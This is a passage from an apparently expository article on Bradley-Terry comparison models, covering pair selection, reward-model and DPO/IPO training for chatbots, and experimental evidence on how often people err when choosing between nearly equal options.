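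One experiment used the preferences of 5,000 people who had each ranked 10 kinds of sushi from a list of 100. After one complete sort, which took slightly fewer than 1,000 comparisons, sorting did as well as methods that calculate the most informative next pair. Those methods took several hours to select 10,000 pairs, while sorting took a fraction of a second. Another experiment used a fitted Bradley-Terry model to simulate answers about which of 6,120 animated images best expressed happiness. Mergesort, a related procedure, reached a given accuracy with about half as many comparisons as random selection. Only the sushi data therefore tested sorting on choices that might not follow the model.

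In these experiments, concentrating on close pairs sometimes gave poor results. *Uncertainty sampling* always selects the two items whose estimated utilities are closest. It performed well on simulated data with 200 items, but on the sushi data it got gradually worse as it used more and more comparisons on a few pairs that were hard to tell apart. On the animated images, a version that needed less computation compared each item with its two nearest neighbors. After a million comparisons, its total displacement was more than five times that of random selection.

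A perfect ranking usually takes too many comparisons to be practical. In the simulation with 200 items, neighbors were 0.2 apart on average, but the closest two would typically be only about 0.001 apart. By the 10.8/d² rule, ordering that pair takes roughly 11 million answers. Maystre and Grossglauser give a smaller lower bound, which grows in proportion to the number of items. Under the 10.8/d² rule, the number of answers grows with the square of the number of items, because the smallest gap shrinks in inverse proportion to that number.

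### Margin and connectivity

Another advantage of quicksort is that its first round compares every item with one common item, which puts all the utilities on one scale. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes how such links between items combine with utility differences, which it calls *margins*, to determine how well a model learns. A fitted model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin, so it can order a pair with a wide margin correctly even when its estimate is poor.

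*Connectivity*, written κ, measures how well the comparisons in a dataset constrain the relative scores of the items on which the researcher will test the model. For any two candidate scoring functions, we can divide their average squared disagreement about the margins of the pairs in the data by the variance of the gap between their scores over the test items. κ is the smallest value of this ratio for any two candidates. It is zero in the earlier example, where people never compare poems with code.

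Assuming that the choices follow Bradley-Terry and that the model can represent the true utilities, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ P(|d| ≥ k) − D·C/(k²κ)

Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly, D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of comparisons. For any positive cutoff k, the bound limits the errors on pairs with margins of at least k and guarantees nothing about the rest. Lowering k includes more pairs, but the penalty grows as 1/k². Since C shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, the number needed to keep the penalty fixed grows as 1/k⁴, much faster than the 1/d² for a single pair. Because this is a worst-case bound, it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting how much data a project needs.

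The experiments used 16 artificial items with known utilities. One experiment kept the order of the items but spaced their utilities evenly, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. The model then learned the order from fewer comparisons, and the benefit was greatest for the pairs that had originally been closest. A developer can't adjust the utilities of real evaluators in this way.

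Another experiment kept the utilities fixed and changed which items appeared in comparisons. At one extreme nearly all comparisons involved good items, and at the other nearly all involved poor ones. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Collecting only comparisons between excellent answers, which are often close pairs, can therefore leave the model with poor estimates for the rest of the scale.

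They also multiplied all utilities by a constant, which has the same effect on choices as changing the temperature. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity improved accuracy when the resulting margins were large, but made no difference when they were small, because noise dominated the answers however well the comparisons linked the items.

### Close in utility, far apart in features

A reward model usually learns how features contribute to utility, so an answer about one pair also gives information about others. Suppose a summary's utility is a weighted sum of how well it explains causes and how well it reports numbers, with unknown weights. The information one answer gives about a weight is then p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in that feature. The first factor is largest for close pairs, and the second for pairs that differ greatly in that feature. The best pair to ask about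 is therefore one like the original flood summaries, which differ in both features but are about equally good to the evaluator. Under the model, a summary and a near-copy with one typo are also a close pair, but an answer about them gives almost no information about the weight on explaining causes.

In *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample*, Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues (2024) base a selection rule on this distinction. The rule scores each pair by multiplying the noise in a single answer by the model's remaining uncertainty about the features on which the two items differ. Uncertainty sampling can keep returning to a pair whose answers will always be split nearly 50–50. Under this rule, each answer about such a pair reduces the uncertainty about those features and so lowers the pair's score, until the rule selects other pairs. On two image-ordering tasks,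 one of them with comparisons by human annotators, the rule needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives tested.

Ge and colleagues show that a researcher who doesn't control which pairs an evaluator compares may be unable to learn how much weight she gives each feature. For example, if one summary in every pair is better on both causes and numbers, an evaluator who makes no errors always picks it, whatever her weights, so even unlimited answers leave the weights unknown. Bradley-Terry noise would help, because the frequency of her errors would depend on the weights. Without noise, the researcher needs pairs in which the two features favor different summaries. Ge and colleagues prove that a researcher who can construct such pairs can learn the weights efficiently.

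### Easy questions or uncertain ones

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, warn against choosing questions only by how much the learner stands to rule out. They imagine a household robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, with all speeds from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely. A common method called volume removal picks the question that eliminates the most hypotheses, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. A correct answer would halve the possibilities, but the person can barely tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is as good as any by this criterion. They think the method works in practice only because the search tends to stop at other questions before reaching one with identical options.

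They propose *information gain* instead, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when she answers. Suppose the robot knows that d is either +3 or −3, with equal probability. It can't predict the answer, but the person is right 95% of the time, so one answer yields about 0.72 bits of information. If d is either +0.1 or −0.1, the robot is just as uncertain, but the answer yields only about 0.002 bits. In simulations, robots that used information gain learned faster than those that used volume removal, and users of a real robot found the questions easier. The method models people with the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options, so the reason for choosing easy questions depends on close pairs being as noisy as the formula predicts.

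Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, seem to recommend the opposite. They consider an observer who watches a doctor decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor treats when the probability of a heart attack is at least c, a threshold that reflects how she weighs needless treatment against a missed case. Any doctor would treat an obvious heart attack, so the observer learns about c only from cases near the threshold. The observer needs at most log(2/δ)/(p_c ε) decisions to find c within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find c within 0.05 with 95% probability. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the bound rises to 738, and if every case is clear, no number of decisions is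 enough.

At the threshold, treating and not treating have equal expected utility, so the most revealing decisions are close pairs. The doctor in this example is uncertain about the patient's condition, but she applies her threshold without error, even when the two options are almost equally good. The number of decisions needed therefore grows as 1/ε, rather than as 1/d² as it does for noisy comparisons. If her decisions near the threshold had Bradley-Terry noise, they would still be informative, but the observer would need many more of them.

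Both papers reject questions that everyone would answer the same way, but they differ on how reliable a person is when her options are nearly equal. The best question also changes as the robot learns. At the start, it can ask about 2 and 8 meters per second, which splits the hypotheses and is easy for most people to answer. Once it knows that the person wants a speed near 5, the remaining hypotheses differ only on options that she finds almost equal, so the questions have to get harder. Bıyık and colleagues found that their method's questions were especially easy at the beginning. They also derive a rule to stop when no remaining question provides enough information to justify asking it. For a pair 0.05 apart, that point comes early in most applications, since settling the order takes about 4,330 answers and improves each later choice by an average of only 0.025 units over tossing a coin.

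## How reward models are trained on the formula

Chatbot developers usually collect only one judgment on each pair of responses, so their reward models have to learn from single choices, any of which may be wrong.

Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined the method with modern neural networks. A person compared two short segments of an agent's behavior, and the researchers modeled the chance of preferring a segment by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to its total reward, with a small allowance for random answers. They trained several models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making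 Tasks* (2021), the amount of feedback could be as little as 1% of the number of actions the agent took. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers applied a similar process to text and could repeat it with new summaries.

### One training step

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot of that name, describes a typical version in detail.

1. An annotator writes a prompt, and two variants of the chatbot each generate a response.
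2. The annotator picks the better response. The dataset records one response as chosen and the other as rejected.
3. The reward model gives each response a score, r. It starts as a copy of the chatbot, with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number.
4. The training program computes the predicted gap, Δr = r(chosen) − r(rejected), and the loss, −log σ(Δr).
5. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average loss over a batch of 512 pairs, then takes the next batch.

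In the Bradley-Terry model with T = 1, σ(Δr) is the probability of the choice the annotator made. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The slope of the loss with respect to Δr is −σ(−Δr). The factor σ(−Δr), called the *gradient weight*, determines how strongly one choice pushes the two scores apart.

| Predicted lead of A | Loss if she picks A | Weight if she picks A | Loss if she picks B | Weight if she picks B |
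|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.475 | 0.74 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 |

When the reward model scores two responses almost equally, either choice by the rater adjusts the scores at about half the maximum strength. When it scores one response 3 points higher, choosing that response barely changes the scores, while choosing the other pushes them in the opposite direction about 20 times as strongly.

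If evaluators pick A with probability p, and Δr here stands for A's predicted lead, the average push in A's favor is p·σ(−Δr) − (1 − p)·σ(Δr). This simplifies to p − σ(Δr), so the pushes balance when the predicted choice probability equals the real one. At a true difference of 3, about 95 weak pushes one way cancel five strong ones the other way. At 0.1, about 52 pushes of medium strength cancel 48 in the opposite direction. Close pairs therefore keep moving the scores even after the model has learned them correctly, and training has to average over many of them.

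### Learning from pairs judged once

In a typical dataset each response appears in one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that this is far too few to estimate a separate utility for every response, which takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model avoids the problem by computing each response's utility from its text. The statistician Springall proposed a simple version in 1973, in which an item's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features.

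Suppose a researcher has 1,000 news articles, each with two summaries that are alike except that one explains causes and the other gives numbers. One evaluator judges each pair once and chooses the causal summary 600 times. A single judgment can't show how often the evaluator would prefer each summary in that pair, but the network uses the same weight w for "explains causes" in every pair, so it can learn the strength of the preference from the frequency across all 1,000. Each of the 600 choices for the causal summary pushes w up with strength 1 − σ(w), where σ is the logistic function, and each of the other 400 pushes it down with strength σ(w). These balance when σ(w) = 0.6, or w ≈ 0.41.

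Pooling depends on how well the network distinguishes similar pairs from different ones. For articles about disasters, evaluators might always prefer summaries that give causes, and for articles about budgets, summaries that give numbers. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of article will learn both strong preferences. If it doesn't distinguish them, it will learn a single weak preference, treat the rest as noise, and assign nearly equal utilities to the summaries in every pair, even though their true utilities are not close.

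Sun and colleagues prove that pooling can work in principle. They assume that each response comes with a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and that utility is a sufficiently smooth function of it. The choice probabilities predicted by a suitable network then converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower for longer embeddings, and embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how much data a developer needs.

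Chatbot rankings use the same formula under much easier conditions. In a *chatbot arena*, people compare responses from two chatbots, and each chatbot has a single utility, like a player in a chess tournament. Sun and colleagues cite an arena from 2024 with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per chatbot on average. If a chatbot's opponents are about as strong as it is and their utilities are already known, 26,000 matches determine its utility with a standard error of about 0.012. The arena doesn't need to pool across features, because it never has to score a chatbot that hasn't played. The noise is also different, because two chatbots may split their matches evenly when one is much better at poetry and the other at code. A close pair of chatbots therefore need not produce close pairs of responses.

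### Training the language model without a separate reward model

After training a reward model, developers usually train the language model to earn high scores from it while staying close to a *reference model*, the version they started from. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the new model generates. π(y) is the new model's probability of giving response y to a prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

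*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use the Bradley-Terry formula to skip the reward model. The method, DPO, can be derived in four steps.

1. For any reward r, the language model that best balances reward against the penalty is π(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z. Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
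3. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. This leaves Δr = βh, where h = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).
4. Putting this gap into the usual loss gives −log σ(βh), which contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute.

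Z can cancel because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, and moving it doesn't change which language model is best.

The gradient weight is still σ(−Δr), but the gap is now computed from the language models. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. In their experiments on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed existing methods, including reinforcement learning with a reward model.

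Step 1 also implies that training can turn a weak preference between close items into a near-certain choice, with or without a separate reward model. If the reference model is equally likely to give A or B, then when the trained model gives one of the two, it gives A with probability σ(d/β), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β as the temperature. Suppose evaluators prefer A 60% of the time, so d = 0.41. With β = 0.1, the ideal language model gives A rather than B 98% of the time.

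### When no label contradicts another

The loss −log σ(Δr) falls from 0.05 at a reward gap of 3 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero. If every recorded choice favors response A, a larger gap therefore always lowers the loss, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. The best-fitting gap is finite if evaluators sometimes pick the other response.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues object to DPO on this ground in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). With an infinite gap, the best language model never gives B, however large β is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model stops working. An infinite gap can easily arise by chance. If evaluators prefer A 80% of the time, three of them will all pick A about half the time. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous, including those on which evaluators would split 52 to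 48. Pooling normally limits the gaps, because evaluators make contradictory choices about similar pairs, but a large network can memorize individual pairs.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that a separate reward model helps because developers regularize it, meaning that they restrain it from fitting the data too closely. The gaps between its scores stay finite, so the penalty for moving away from the original language model remains effective. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, loses this protection, though developers can still stop training early. Reward models can overfit too. Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models on each comparison only once, after finding in earlier experiments that longer training could lead to overfitting.

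Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, *identity preference optimization* (IPO). Bradley-Terry training in effect maximizes the log odds of being preferred, so that going from 99% to 99.3% counts for as much as going from 50% to 60%. IPO maximizes the probability itself. Its loss for one comparison is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))²

A single choice now has a finite target, 1/(2β). Conflicting choices have targets with opposite signs. If a prompt has only two possible responses and evaluators pick A with probability p, the best value of h is (2p − 1)/(2β), while DPO's best value is log(p/(1 − p))/β.

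| Share of choices for A | Best value of βh, DPO | Best value of βh, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

For close pairs, IPO's value is about a quarter of DPO's, but a smaller β would remove this difference. The two methods differ in substance only on lopsided pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which amplifies the learning signal from close pairs and dampens it for clear ones. This criticism holds for a pair that has one label and that the network treats in isolation, but when the network pools many similar close pairs, their conflicting labels mostly cancel.

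The evidence for IPO in that paper comes from toy problems. In one, the dataset had three responses and one choice for each pair. A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO ended up always giving A at every penalty strength tested, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

### Margins for stronger preferences

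Annotators can also report preference strength directly. Meta's annotators rated each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). The Llama 2 loss used these ratings to set a *margin*, m:

−log σ(Δr − m)

With a margin m, the gradient weight becomes σ(m − Δr), where Δr is the predicted gap between the two scores. If "significantly better" has a margin of 3, a pair with a predicted gap of 3 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.047, so training keeps pushing its scores apart. A "negligibly better" pair has a margin of 0, so its loss is the ordinary one. Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness data and measured how often the reward model agreed with annotators.

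| Margins, from strongest rating to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains are small and come mainly from the clearest pairs. On the closest pairs, the larger margins did slightly worse than no margin, though the 0.2-point difference may be due to chance.

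Margins also change what the scores mean. Suppose evaluators pick A 90% of the time and give every choice the strongest rating, whichever way it goes. Without a margin, the fitted gap is 2.2, the log odds of the choice. With a margin of 3, it is about 5.1, so σ(Δr) no longer predicts how often people choose A. Meta found that margins pushed scores toward two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

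Its next model family dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. This fits the argument about pooling, since with more comparisons the frequencies carry more of the information that the ratings had supplied. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most developers still discard the magnitude of ratings and record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Other methods set a margin without ratings. SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that needs no reference model, adds a margin term to its loss, as covered in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025).

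### Where the formula is still in use

In open research, the Bradley-Terry loss was still a common choice in 2024 and 2025. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses for training reward models and found that Bradley-Terry gave the best balance across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Its 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* describes DPO, which uses the same loss, as widely adopted.

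Some developers use both forms. Meta trained a reward model for Llama 3, and *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta chose DPO over reinforcement learning to train the language model because DPO needed less computation and performed better. A separate reward model remains useful with DPO because, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes, it can pick the best of several responses when the chatbot is in use.

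Developers don't need the formula when a program can check the response, as with a math problem that has a known answer or code that must pass tests. These *verifiable rewards* involve no comparisons, so they have no comparison noise. Developers can also use a *generative grader*, a language model that writes an assessment and then a verdict. A grader can replace the reward model or only the human evaluator, since developers can train a Bradley-Terry reward model or run DPO on a grader's choices as well as on people's. Neither alternative makes the Bradley-Terry loss obsolete for qualities that no program can check, such as tone. But the evidence that developers still use this loss comes mostly from open research up to 2025, which can't establish how the largest developers now divide their training among these methods.

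### Whether better models produce closer pairs

Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons and training, each time drawing new pairs of responses from the latest version of the language model. Meta did this because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on. If both responses in a pair get better each time, evaluators may have to choose between responses that are increasingly close in quality.

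The utility difference between two responses depends on how widely the model's responses vary, not on their average quality, so improving a model doesn't necessarily bring its responses closer in utility. In the formula from step 1 of the DPO derivation, if the utilities of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the trained model's utilities follow a bell curve with the same width and a mean s²/β higher. Two random responses would then be as far apart as before. Pairs get closer if quality has a ceiling, for instance when most responses to an easy question are already correct and complete.

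*Llama 2* gives direct evidence that annotators saw less difference between paired responses over time. Over 14 weekly batches of comparisons, the share rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to its chatbots improving, which left annotators to choose between two equally good responses. The shift occurred even though Meta drew the two responses from different model variants to keep them diverse.

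In the same period, Meta also hired more annotators and deliberately moved from simple prompts to complex ones, and the average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer, more complex responses may be harder to compare even when their utilities are far apart. Each rating records how close two responses seemed to one annotator, so a rating that they are close could reflect noisier judgment as well as a smaller utility difference. The trend is therefore good evidence that comparisons got harder, but weaker evidence that utilities got closer.

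If utility differences do halve, ordering each pair as reliably as before takes four times as many answers. Llama 3's developers avoided such pairs in two ways. For some prompts, annotators edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave the reward model a third response ranked above the other two. Meta also filtered out pairs with "similar responses". The Llama 2 report uses that phrase for pairs rated "negligibly better", so the filter probably removed pairs whose responses seemed close in quality, whether or not they shared many features. Such filtering removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the conflicting choices that keep the fitted gaps from growing too large.

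## How often people err on close pairs

Researchers usually estimate utility differences from the same choices that those differences are supposed to explain. This can make it circular to test whether people err more on close pairs. If evaluators pick summary A 60 times out of 100, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a utility difference of d = 0.41. Putting that value back into the formula returns 60%, so the same choices can't show the prediction to be wrong.

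With many items the prediction can fail, but fitting a model still makes noise look orderly. Suppose ten evaluators ignore the text and toss a coin for every pair among ten summaries. Some summaries will win more of their 90 comparisons by luck. A fitted model will typically put the luckiest summary about 0.6 units above the unluckiest and predict that it wins 65% of comparisons between the two. On average, it will have won about 65% of them in those same tosses, but it would win 50% in a new round.

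To avoid this, a researcher has to get the utility difference from something other than the choices under test. Several designs do so:

- **Physical magnitudes.** People say which of two lines is longer, and the researcher measures the lines.
- **Fixed payoffs.** The experimenter decides what each option pays, so the better option is known in advance.
- **Separate ratings.** People rate each item on its own before comparing any. The ratings are themselves noisy.
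- **Repeated questions.** The same person answers the same question several times. This measures inconsistency without estimating any utilities, but the researcher still needs another measure to say which pairs are close.

A researcher can also estimate utilities from some of a person's choices and test how well they predict the rest. In the coin-toss example, utilities fitted to the first round would predict the second no better than chance.

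### Lines and bets

In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) asked people to choose between two lines and paid them more the longer the line they chose. The lines in the 60 pairs differed by half a millimeter to 1.9 centimeters. People could see only one line at a time but could switch between them for as long as they liked. Errors became gradually more frequent as the lengths converged.

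Each pair appeared once at a high rate of pay and once at half that rate. If errors depended only on utility differences, and utility were proportional to money, doubling the pay would double d and square the odds of a correct choice. Someone who was right 60% of the time at the low rate would be right 69% of the time at the high rate. People took longer and looked at the lines more often when the pay was higher, but Duffy and Smith found no increase in correct choices. They acknowledge that the difference in pay may have been too small to matter. If it was large enough, the noise probably comes from how people see the lines, which higher pay doesn't change. People would then be more likely to choose correctly with a gap of 1.86 centimeters at the low rate than with a gap of 0.93 centimeters at the high rate, though both gaps were worth $2.

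Mosteller and Nogee (1951) had looked for the same pattern in gambling much earlier. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, they offered people bets at poker dice. Their graphs suggest that the share of accepted bets rose along an S-shaped curve as the utility of betting increased. But they built the utility scale from the bets to which people were indifferent, so, as they acknowledged, the curve had to pass through 50% at a utility difference of zero. They also selected which participants' graphs to print. These choices make the experiment weak evidence about errors.

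Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) later avoided this problem in *The gradual nature of economic errors* by using decisions that had an objectively correct answer regardless of how a person felt about risk. Error rates still changed gradually with the difference in expected value (an option's average payout).

### The same question four times

Most choices have no objectively correct answer, so researchers often measure inconsistency instead. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, cites a finding by the economist Graham Loomes that as many as 30% of people choose differently when they see the same pair of lotteries (lists of prizes with their probabilities) again. Ryan thinks this is too much variation to attribute to indifference.

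Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, tested whether this inconsistency grows as utilities converge. They gave 103 students 57 pairs of lotteries. They showed 20 of the pairs once, only to estimate each student's attitude to risk, and the other 37 four times each, in random order and never twice in a row. The students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases. Answers tended to be more consistent on pairs with larger differences in estimated utility, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs after averaging over students.

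Seven of the pairs came from a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who had labeled some of them "hard" and others "easy". Students changed their answer at least once in 50.5% of cases on the hard pairs, compared with 1.5% on the easy pairs. We can convert these figures into rough error rates, where an error means picking the lottery the student would pick less often in the long run. If every student had the same choice probability on every hard pair, the error rate would be about 16%. If some students effectively chose at random while the rest always gave the same answer, it would average about 29%. Both calculations give less than 1% for the easy pairs. They also assume that the four answers were independent. If students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, the true error rates would be higher.

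The error rate on the hard pairs was therefore well below the 50% expected at d = 0. One reason is that Agranov and Ortoleva chose these pairs using a pretest, looking for ones on which people took a long time and split almost evenly. People with different attitudes to risk can split evenly even when many of them have a clear preference, so a pair that is hard for the group may not be close for everyone in it.

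Agranov and Ortoleva had concluded that differences in expected utility did little to explain inconsistent choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the "easy" and "hard" labels hid the effect. Expected values differed by $15 to $60 in the easy pairs and by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs, so a regression that includes the labels leaves little for the utility difference to explain. In the new data on these seven pairs, adding the "hard" label cut the estimated effect of the utility difference by more than half, although the effect remained statistically significant. The 30 new pairs filled the gap between the two groups, and students changed their answers on 16% of them.

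This is good evidence that errors increase as utilities converge, but the utility difference is a poor predictor of what one person will do on one pair, since it explained only about 5% of the variation in consistency across individual students and pairs. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, because four answers are a crude measure of consistency and 20 choices give only a rough estimate of someone's attitude to risk.

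People might also change their answers on purpose. Some economists argue that a person torn between two lotteries may prefer a mixture of them, and that repeated questions let her create one. If so, sometimes picking the lower-utility lottery is not an error. To test this, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let the students choose a mixture directly, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of getting the lottery with the higher expected value. The students did so in 945 cases, mostly on pairs that were fairly close. The mixture matched the proportions of their four earlier answers in only 15% of these cases.

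Someone who deliberately chose at random each time, with the same probabilities as her preferred mixture, would match that mixture exactly only about 40% of the time. The observed rate of 15% is far lower, and in 61% of the 945 cases the student had given the same answer all four times. Most of the inconsistency therefore looks like noise, although some people like to randomize when they can.

### Agreement on chatbot answers and summaries

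The evidence from language-model feedback is less direct, because most datasets record one judgment per pair and nobody knows the true utilities. Researchers often report the rate at which two people agree. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions.

An agreement rate does not determine an error rate. If two evaluators each err independently with probability e on a pair, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 73% then means an error rate of about 16%, if e is the same for every pair. But 73% could also come from a dataset in which evaluators always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose almost at random on the other 54%. The average error rate would then be about 27%, nearly all of it on pairs where the wrong choice loses little utility. Any other mixture gives a figure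 between these two. An "error" here is a choice that differs from the majority's, so it includes lasting differences in taste.

The researchers' comparisons in Stiennon et al. are more useful because the researchers classified pairs by where the summaries came from, not by how people judged them. By the same calculation, their 65% agreement on two summaries from one model means an error rate between 23% and 35%, and their 80% agreement on pairs that included a human-written reference means one between 11% and 20%. These ranges don't overlap, so errors were more common on the pairs that were probably closer in utility. However, two summaries from one model may also share more features, and the figures come from a small group of people.

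Meta's results for Llama 2 show a similar pattern across its four ratings of preference strength. A reward model can't predict annotators' choices more accurately than someone who knew every choice probability, so annotators err no more often than the model mispredicts their choices. The best accuracies in Meta's test of margins imply that annotators erred on at most about 19% of pairs rated "significantly better" and 45% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". The true rates could be much lower, because the reward model also made mistakes.

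These ratings are not independent of the choices, since annotators gave both at the same time. Suppose every pair had the same utility difference of 0.41, so that annotators picked the better response 60% of the time. An annotator who happened to get a strong impression in favor of one response would rate it "significantly better". With logistic noise, annotators would be right up to 69% of the time when their impressions were strongest and about 50% of the time when they were weakest, even though all pairs were equally close. This could explain some of the pattern in Meta's data. The same concern applies to the small three-day retest, in which people repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones.

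Apart from the retest, all of this evidence concerns summaries and answers from models released between 2020 and 2023. We can't infer from it how often people err when they compare the longer and better answers of current chatbots.

### Noise in four preference datasets

Shen and colleagues also compared four public datasets by training reward models on each. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, the LMSYS data come from a chatbot arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety. In UltraFeedback, language models produced both the responses and the rankings, so its noise can't be used to measure human error.

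In one experiment, researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 30% of pairs to see how much noise the reward models could tolerate. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. This is plausible because the swaps shrink a majority without reversing it. If evaluators pick A with probability p, flipping 30% of labels changes that to 0.3 + 0.4p, so 90% becomes 66% and 60% becomes 54%. A reward model with enough data will still rank A first. But A's lead over 50% is only 40% as large as before, so ordering a close pair takes about six times as many answers.

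The percentages also make the models look more robust than they are. Guessing is right half the time, so a model whose best accuracy was 65% would still retain 77% of it by guessing. The lowest share retained was 79%, by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model retained 93%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it had less to learn from the altered labels.

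As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. They moved faster with HH-RLHF and LMSYS than with the other two datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. But the labels depend only on the ratio d/T, so less confident predictions could mean either that annotators were careless or that they had to compare answers of nearly equal quality.

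HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback. The responses in each HH-RLHF pair came from the same family of language models. Shen and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, which capture wording and subject matter, not quality. They trained reward models only on pairs below a similarity cutoff. For the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters, this often worked better than training on the same number of random pairs. For models with at least a billion parameters, it worked about as well. If similar responses had much noisier labels, leaving them out should have helped the larger models too.

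Adding noise even improved the models' calibration. With 30% of labels flipped, *calibration error*, the average difference between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 on UltraFeedback. The original reward model had been overconfident, and the contradictory labels kept the predicted gaps from growing too large.

### Labels that mostly contradict the reward

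In a simulated task, a program can compute the reward for each recorded movement, so researchers can check human labels against it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* for two datasets in which people compared clips of a robot hand handling a pen. In one dataset, 60% of the labels favored the clip with the lower reward, compared with 55% in the other.

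Under Bradley-Terry noise, annotators would contradict that reward at most half the time on average. The model gives the clip with the higher reward a choice probability above one half, and raising the temperature brings that probability closer to one half but never below it.

Chance could explain an observed rate above 50%, depending on the number of labels. With 100 labels, a rate of 60% would be two standard errors above 50%, and a rate of 55% would be only one. With 1,000 labels, either rate would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

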